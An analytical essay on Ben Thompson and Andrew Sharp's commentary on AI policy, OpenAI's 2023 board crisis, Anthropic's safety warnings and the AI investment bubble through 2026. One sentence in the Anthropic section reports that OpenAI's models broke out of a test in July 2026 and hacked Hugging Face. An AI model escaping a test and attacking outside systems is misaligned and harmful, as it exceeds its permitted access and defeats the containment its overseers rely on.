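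This does not justify the order itself, since a duty to file reports might not have stopped such a catastrophe. The mere possibility of extinction also cannot justify every restriction, or nobody could build anything. But Thompson's argument also assumes that early rules are hard to undo, and this order was easy to undo. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

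Federal policy then turned against state regulation. NYU Stern's *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025) describes a December 2025 order that let the attorney general sue states over their AI laws or withhold money from them. A later White House order gave guidance to companies building the most advanced models. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* describes it as promoting AI while taking account of security. When the Trump administration showed an interest in overseeing models, the blog Birchtree reprinted Thompson's 2023 criticisms with Biden's name removed and wondered whether Thompson would be consistent. In June 2026, according to Stratechery's summary, he thought the administration was "very likely wrong" about Anthropic's model Fable but that this was ultimately Anthropic's responsibility.

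### Altman's removal and return

Two weeks after the executive order episode, the argument about risk seemed to break out inside OpenAI. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board, and Brockman then resigned. Altman negotiated over the weekend to return, but on Sunday the board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, who put the probability of AI doom between 5% and 50%. Just before midnight Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

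Stratechery published *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* at this point. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman and now said he regretted it. Tuesday's Sharp Tech episode covered OpenAI's recruiting, the groundswell of support for Altman, and the "blindspots" of both the board and Microsoft. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that kept only one of the directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo.

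The board could do this because of how OpenAI was set up. Its founders made it a non-profit in 2015, promising research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Thompson was cynical about this at the time. He thought Altman and Elon Musk lacked the data that Google and Facebook had, and were offering idealistic researchers a mission instead. Musk left in 2018 and stopped funding OpenAI. Altman then created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay them a limited profit. Microsoft became a minority owner, but the non-profit's board kept control, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission above any obligation to make money.

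Although Thompson disliked the board's politics, he concluded that the directors were doing their job. If they believed Altman was not building AI for the benefit of humanity, they were entitled to dismiss him, however much value they destroyed. He blamed OpenAI's structure. OpenAI had given Microsoft rights to its technology in exchange for computing power, so the board had authority over Altman but no leverage over Microsoft. An organisation founded to develop AI safely seemed about to hand its work and staff to Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world. Thompson welcomed only the loss of what he called a "myth", the belief that a company can be properly organised as something other than a for-profit corporation.

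Thompson also admitted he had been wrong to admire Microsoft's bet on a partner that had no duty to make money. He published a paragraph he had cut from an article earlier that month, saying he was nervous that Altman owned no shares in OpenAI, because answering to shareholders keeps "messianic impulses" in check. He had worried that OpenAI's structure left Altman unconstrained, but Altman then lost his job because of that structure.

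The events support a narrower conclusion than Thompson's. They show that a board can't govern a company whose computers belong to one investor and whose staff will leave together. The staff had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since a sale of employee shares was pending at a valuation of about $86 billion. Self-interest, which Thompson calls the best way to align people with companies, aligned them with Altman and against the board, which was responsible for the mission. That may reassure someone who wants profit to drive AI development, but the board was set up for cases where profit and safety conflict.

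The board said it dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and did not cite safety. Thompson endorsed a column by Eric Newcomer, who reported that some directors felt they could not oversee a company if they could not believe its chief executive. Most coverage, including an Atlantic article that Thompson quoted at length, attributed the dismissal to a fight between a commercial tribe and one frightened of AI. Thompson warned that this explanation fitted his existing opinions too well.

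His caution was justified. In May 2024 Helen Toner, who had voted as a director to remove Altman, said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. A law firm's review for the new board, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

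Sharp Tech returned to the story on 27 November, and its reading list began with a Bloomberg report that called Altman's return a "chaotic win" for Microsoft. Thompson's forecasts from the Sunday night were less accurate than his analysis. Microsoft did not get OpenAI's staff for nothing, and Thompson spent much of 2026 writing about the safety claims of Anthropic, which he had called "increasingly tenuous" as an independent company.

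### Anthropic and the warnings of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release, largely because of its skill at hacking. Stratechery listed reasons to be sceptical but added that if Anthropic was right, "that raises even deeper concerns". Two months later the company released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson sympathised with people who thought the warnings were marketing, but he no longer thought the company was pretending. In a passage White quotes in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, Thompson argues that its safety justifications work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". In his view, the company sincerely believes that it alone takes superintelligence seriously, and this belief excuses a series of decisions that also help its business.

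Reece (2026) quotes an example from the same month, in which Thompson saw cutting off competitors as "a hard-nosed but understandable business decision", while Anthropic's supporters saw it as a regrettable safety measure. This is a change from 2023, when Thompson described the AI companies' lobbying as among the most cynical attempts at regulatory capture the industry had seen.

It is harder to tell whether Thompson has become more worried about the technology. His 2023 remark that cyberattacks were already trivial looks weak now that a model has been held back for its hacking ability. Yet when OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Stratechery called the takeaways "more encouraging than people realize". He returns to the danger of who holds power. In 2023 he was concerned about executives with no financial stake in what they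 controlled. a16z describes Anthropic's later standoff with the Department of War as a collision between AI power and state power. During that standoff, Thompson said that governments would find it "intolerable" for a private executive to make such decisions, according to the transcript site StationLM.

The subject reached a much larger audience that September. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% (Fortune, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

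In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) called the resulting debate healthy, though he described some of those involved as "obsessed with doomsday scenarios". He wrote that the proposal to slow down might be sincere, but that a slowdown would also give the leading laboratories useful time to catch up with the consequences of their own models. The following month, Alexander replied to commentators who see a corporate plot. He pointed out that independent experts are just as concerned, and that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. These points count strongly against Thompson's 2023 article, but less against his 2026 position, in which he accepts that the laboratories mean what they say and considers what else they gain.

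Sharp Tech discussed "normies and AI risk" in 2025, normies being people outside the technology world, and an episode the following week included a listener's reply. In 2026, after Sharp discussed what he calls a "sci-fi rendition" of a hack by OpenAI's agents, another listener rebuked him for not speaking up for normies who were terrified. He answered with his own opinion in a column on 18 September. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) says that AI anxiety is rational, but that the previous ten days of conversation had been "absurd and irresponsible". Those ten days began at about the time of Coxon's post. Without an earlier statement from Sharp for comparison, the column can't show whether he has changed his mind.

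## Was the AI boom hype or a platform shift?

In January 2023, in *AI and the Big Five*, Thompson called AI a "new epoch in technology". The notes to the 9 February episode don't include the hosts' answer to the listener who asked for the bear case, the argument that AI would disappoint. People who dismiss a technology as hype may mean that it doesn't work, that users will get bored of it, or that its builders will never earn back what they spend. One of these complaints can be right while the others are wrong. Nineteenth-century railways worked and stayed in use for generations, but the boom that built them ended in a crash. A platform shift, a change in the basic technology on which companies build their products, requires a technology that works and that people keep using, but it can happen even if the early investors lose money.

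### Whether it works

In 2023, the obvious argument against the AI boom was that language models make things up. Sharp was still worried about this in April 2024. In Sharp Tech's *Nvidia & AI Bubble Questions* (2024), a listener, Jerry, asked whether companies with privileged access to Nvidia's chips might eventually lose to outsiders who found a better method. The transcript runs Jerry's email into the question that follows, but that question is about "Jerry's theory" and almost certainly comes from Sharp. He called hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) a real problem for businesses, and said the industry had spent a year responding with more computing power. "It's like the sledgehammer keeps getting bigger," he said. He thought a different approach might emerge.

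Thompson considered it an open question whether the existing design needed only more computing power or a new algorithm. Big companies were betting on computing power because they could afford it. He said a new method might not hurt Nvidia, because programmers can adapt its graphics chips (GPUs) to new work, while chips specialised for today's models are less flexible.

The industry then made progress in both ways. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) treats OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, as the first turning point after ChatGPT. Earlier models settled on an answer as they wrote it, so a bad early guess could ruin the rest. o1 worked through a problem first and could abandon an attempt that was going wrong. Useful agents followed in late 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began completing tasks that took hours. An agent combines a model with ordinary software,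 called a harness, that can run other programs. The harness has the model write code, runs it, and tries again if it doesn't work, without waiting for a person. Sharp was right to expect a change of approach, though the new methods also use far more computing power than the old ones.

Agents resolve most of the 2023 complaint for work that a computer can test. An agent can run a calculator to do a sum, which ChatGPT could not do in December 2022. A computer can't test an essay on Hobbes in the same way, and Thompson limits his strongest claim to "verifiable use cases like coding".

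### Whether people keep using it

The episode of 20 July 2023 linked to a report that ChatGPT was losing users. After the euphoria of December 2022, the decline could have meant that chatbots were a novelty, or that students had less homework to use them for in summer. One summer's figures could not show which explanation was right, but the novelty theory now looks weak. In November 2025, Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* described consumers as adopting AI faster than any other technology product. Later that month, according to Sharp Tech's notes, the hosts compared their own daily uses of AI in a Thanksgiving mailbag.

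Chatbot visits are also a poor measure if people use AI inside other products. Sharp Tech's *Big Questions About an AI Future* (2024), published on 30 May, looked at language models 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The hosts discussed where AI might cause upheaval at work, and whether it would be a feature for all the big companies or a product that set one winner apart. People can use a feature inside Word or the iPhone without choosing a new supplier. Sharp Tech's reading list includes a Bloomberg article on Apple's bet that its giant user base would help it win. The hosts also discussed frustration that big technology companies still controlled the mainstream uses of AI, although it is unclear from the episode description which of them was frustrated.

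In January 2025 they discussed Thompson's article "AI's Uneven Arrival". According to Metacast (2025), they looked to the history of digital advertising for clues about why AI's benefits would probably reach some people well before others. The transcript of Sharp Tech's *Google's AI Spending and a Bubble Temperature Check* (2026) shows Thompson using similar history. In his account, early websites put advertisements next to articles because newspapers had done so. The real money came years after the dot-com crash, with the feed, an endless stream of material selected for each user.

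Thompson expects companies to repeat the mistake by giving AI jobs that were designed for people. He thinks Amazon handled robots better. Its warehouse workers used to walk to the shelves, but after buying the robot maker Kiva Systems, Amazon reorganised its warehouses so that robots bring the shelves to the workers. He expects new companies to rebuild office work just as thoroughly, while established ones decide that AI doesn't work for them and "slowly die".

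That would be a platform shift, but it has been slower than investors feared. In early 2026, investors worried that AI would replace business software and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off the value of the companies that sell it. The hosts discussed this "SaaSmageddon" on 6 February. The payments company Stripe later examined 72,000 software businesses outside AI and found that their revenue growth had sped up to more than 30% a year. This finding appears in *2026.46* (Thompson and Sharp, 2026), in an advertisement for Stripe, which sponsors both Stratechery and the podcast. The youngest companies grew fastest, so the figure may not reassure the large, older ones whose shares fell. Still, it suggests that demand for ordinary software has not suddenly collapsed.

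In Sharp Tech's *Deep Research and OpenAI's Business Model* (21 March 2025), the hosts considered how AI "might--or might not--change" white-collar work. Thompson also made a "confession" about an old prediction from his earlier podcast Exponent, which the notes don't identify. A year later he expected a wave of layoffs. He thought that some companies would use AI as an excuse to undo excessive hiring, but that agents would also let them manage with far fewer people. By June 2026 he warned that engineers extrapolate too readily from coding to all knowledge work. Most jobs, he said, combine digital tasks with managing people and sorting out odd cases in the hallway. He still thought AI would take over the vast majority of digital work.

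Agents also make the number of users less informative. One person can run several at once, so demand for computing can soar even if most people never use one. Thompson thinks most consumers don't want to pay for AI, whereas companies have always paid for software that makes their staff more productive. The 2023 report about lost users was a warning about ChatGPT as a consumer product, but it would be much less relevant to a business in which a few thousand programmers keep agents working all night.

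### Nvidia's sales

Whether the spending will pay off is a harder question, which the show approached through Nvidia. The 29 August 2023 episode linked to a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's sales were surging and to an earlier Sharp Tech discussion of Nvidia that covered the history of Sun Microsystems. Thompson later called Sun arguably the Nvidia of the dot-com era, because start-ups spent a large share of their venture capital on its expensive servers. Sun's sales were real but showed only that its customers had raised money, and Nvidia's 2023 sales were limited as evidence in the same way.

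By April 2024, one of the hosts could cite an estimate, reported in the Wall Street Journal, that the AI industry had spent $50 billion on Nvidia chips for training models and brought in $3 billion in revenue. The comparison is a little unfair because chips last for several years. Spread over five years, the chips would cost $10 billion a year, which is still more than three times the revenue, not counting electricity or staff.

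Thompson said the market felt "a little frothy" but was not yet a bubble, and he asked how useful all this computing was. The transcript attributes another remark to Thompson that seems to be Sharp's, since Thompson goes on to answer it. The speaker found it plausible that "this is a bubble but it's directionally correct", with everyone a couple of years early. On this view, the technology would eventually justify the enthusiasm, but too late for many of the people who had paid for it.

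### What a bubble leaves behind

On 26 September 2025, the hosts answered six questions about the AI bubble, covering Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, Oracle's financing and a looming power shortage. In *The Benefits of Bubbles*, in November, Thompson wrote that "this is a bubble". OpenAI had agreed to deals worth $1.4 trillion and reported revenue of $13 billion. He called this a gap of two orders of magnitude, but the comparison sets many years of spending against one year of revenue. If OpenAI spread the deals over ten years, they would still cost $140 billion a year, or about eleven times its reported revenue.

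Thompson's case for bubbles comes from the economist Carlota Perez, whose book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* appeared in 2002, after the dot-com crash. Perez found a pattern in railways, electricity and cars. During installation, speculators pay for infrastructure that makes no financial sense at the time. Then the bubble bursts, and during deployment other people put the infrastructure to use. Telecoms companies in the 1990s borrowed heavily to lay far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and many went bankrupt. The fibre remained, and Thompson credits it with making today's internet effectively free.

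Bankruptcy matters here because it wipes out the cost of construction. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to build a power station and fails. A buyer who gets the station for $200 million can profit at prices that would have ruined the builder.

AI chips fit this pattern badly. Cloud companies write them off over five years, which Thompson thought might be generous, so a glut of old chips would not be useful for long. He hoped the lasting benefits would come from chip factories and, above all, power. Microsoft's finance chief had said the company's data centre sites and power supply would last 15 to 20 years. Thompson thought AI would have done "tremendous good for humanity" even if all it did was spur a great deal of new electricity generation.

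Thompson cited a second benefit of bubbles from Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber's book *Boom*, which argues that a bubble gets many people to work on the same vision of the future at once. In 1999 Microsoft, racing to beat the browser company Netscape, invented a way for a web page to fetch new data without reloading. This made it practical to do real work in a browser and helped end the dominance of Microsoft's own Windows. Thompson hoped the AI bubble would fund similar inventions, which last longer than any chip.

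The hosts discussed the article on 7 November, in an episode where "an emailer objects to the discussion of Bubble benefits". The description doesn't spell out the objection, but the rest of the episode suggests a strong one. The hosts also discussed OpenAI's finance chief raising the idea of a federal "backstop" for its financing, and a backlash against AI as hiring shrank and electricity prices rose. Unlike shareholders and lenders, the taxpayers behind a government guarantee don't choose their risks, and neither do households with higher electricity bills or workers who lose their jobs in the recession that Thompson expects.

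Thompson acknowledges these costs. In his and Sharp's *Frothiness and the Future*, he wrote that the downsides of bubbles are so severe "precisely because the upsides are so remarkable". That can't be true of bubbles in general. The American housing bubble of the 2000s did enormous damage, and Hobart and Huber themselves put it in a separate, much more harmful category. Thompson shows that a crash can leave something valuable behind, but not that the gains will outweigh the losses this time or that the people who lose will share in the gains.

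### No bubble, then a bubble again

On 30 January 2026 the show discussed Meta's plans to spend $135 billion, with a segment called "The 'AI Bubble' Bubble?". The title suggests that talk of a bubble was itself overblown, but Sharp and Thompson's published list of topics doesn't say what they concluded. In *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, from the same month, Thompson discussed his concern that the chip manufacturer TSMC was being too cautious about spending.

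Six weeks later, Thompson reversed his November judgement in *Agents Over Bubbles*. Agents had created far more demand for computing than could be supplied, he wrote, and companies would pay for them because they could raise revenue as well as cut costs. He also thought OpenAI and Anthropic would be more profitable than he had expected, because if an agent works well only when its model and harness are designed together, customers can't simply swap in a cheaper model. According to Thompson and Sharp's summary in *Please Listen to My Podcast*, that week's episode presented the agent software OpenClaw as evidence that this last theory was wrong. A day after the article, the investor Paul Kedrosky took the opposite view on bubbles in The Ringer's *Yes AI Is a Bubble There Is No Question* (2026), arguing that it would be the first time in economic history if conditions like these did not produce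 one.

In 2024 Thompson had said that a bubble arrives when everyone agrees there isn't one, and in March 2026 he admitted that his own change of mind might be a sign of one. The joke is a poor test because it treats confidence as evidence of a bubble and alarm as evidence against one, whatever the finances look like.

By mid-June Thompson was again saying that "we're likely in a bubble". A listener called Antonio had first felt this while reading Thompson's article on Google's sale of shares, and suggested that the models themselves would be the lasting asset. Thompson gave a longer list: power stations, memory factories, better rockets from SpaceX and perhaps a revived Intel. Companies such as Uber were reining in their AI spending because they saw no return, and he said the bubble might burst once "it doesn't work" became a popular meme. He imagined people in 2055 looking back on it as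 a little bump around 2028.

The reversals are less contradictory than they look, because in March Thompson was writing about demand for computing, and by the summer he was worrying about who would pay until the revenue arrived. *AI热潮的终局，是19世纪铁路泡沫？*, a Chinese news report by 龙, summarises an interview in which Thompson ranked money above chips and electricity as the most urgent problem. He said technology companies had used up their spare cash, then run through the debt market in about a year, and were now selling shares. He compared this to the railways, which took decades to pay off but relied on debts that fell due much sooner.

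Nvidia has been helping its customers keep buying by guaranteeing part of the commitments of smaller cloud companies, which can then borrow more cheaply. Thompson regards the guarantee as a hidden discount because Nvidia takes on risk that doesn't show up in its profit margins. In August, Thompson (2026) warned in *AI* that Nvidia's new ways of raising money for customers were "expanding the risk of the AI buildout significantly".

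These arrangements weaken the March argument too. Cloud companies say they can't meet demand, but some of that demand comes from AI laboratories spending investors' money and from firms that borrow with Nvidia's help. If the financing stopped, so would part of the demand. In June, a listener called Bill proposed a more useful indicator, the profit margins of cloud businesses, which should flatten or fall once supply catches up. Thompson agreed that he would expect margins to drop when there was enough computing capacity, though Google might keep its margins up for longer if its own chips kept its costs below everyone else's.

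### The bear case in November 2026

Anthropic's filing for a share sale has since given the bears better evidence than they had in 2023. In the November newsletter, Thompson reads the filing as showing that the company earns very high margins when customers use its models, and that its enormous computing bill comes from research and development. Competition with other leading laboratories determines the size of that bill, which "looked set to surpass revenue sooner rather than later". So the crude bear case, that every answer loses money, is wrong about Anthropic. The bears can still argue that selling AI is profitable but that keeping up with rivals uses up the profits.

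Credit had also tightened by then. Both parties had campaigned against data centres in the midterm elections, and Thompson afterwards considered what would happen if Americans kept blocking them. More than a quarter of the capacity planned in the United States by 2030 is in Texas, where the incoming governor had promised a moratorium. Thompson thought a forced slowdown would help the laboratories' finances, because they could not outspend one another so freely. Big cloud companies would also gain because they already have sites, while start-ups would struggle to get cheap computing.

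This conflicts with his hopes of the previous year. Perez's pattern depends on overbuilding, and if voters prevent a glut, a crash will leave less cheap capacity behind. Thompson made this point himself, writing that users might miss out on an equivalent of the free internet services that followed the dot-com bust.

### Sharp's view of the boom

Sharp has published far less on the subject than Thompson. In a short item he signed in *Stratechery Plus Update* in mid-2025, he said one could make the case that Google had "underinvested in AI infrastructure" after ChatGPT, which suggests he didn't think the whole boom was hype. In June 2026, the speaker reading out listeners' emails, who is probably Sharp despite the transcript's labels, said, "It's feeling pretty bubbly right now." He complained that one group of people had spent three years seizing on any evidence of a bubble, but he took the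 new reports of companies cutting back seriously enough to ask Thompson about them.

His doubts seem to have shifted from whether more chips could cure hallucinations, in 2024, to whether customers were getting their money's worth, in 2026. In both years he suspected that investors were too early. This evidence is a handful of remarks, some of which a transcription program attributed to the wrong speaker, so it suggests a tendency at most.

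In November 2026, in a comparison of the chip makers AMD and Intel, Sharp contrasted "skyrocketing enterprise demand" with flat consumer sales. That week Jensen Huang's 32 years as Nvidia's chief executive ended suddenly, and the hosts recorded an episode about it within hours. Sharp's column on the same day, "Jensen Huang Was Always Going to Lose", attributes Huang's fall to four years of putting his own judgement above the American government's. The most recent episode, on 4 December, covered the future of shopping and listeners' questions about Anthropic and advertising.
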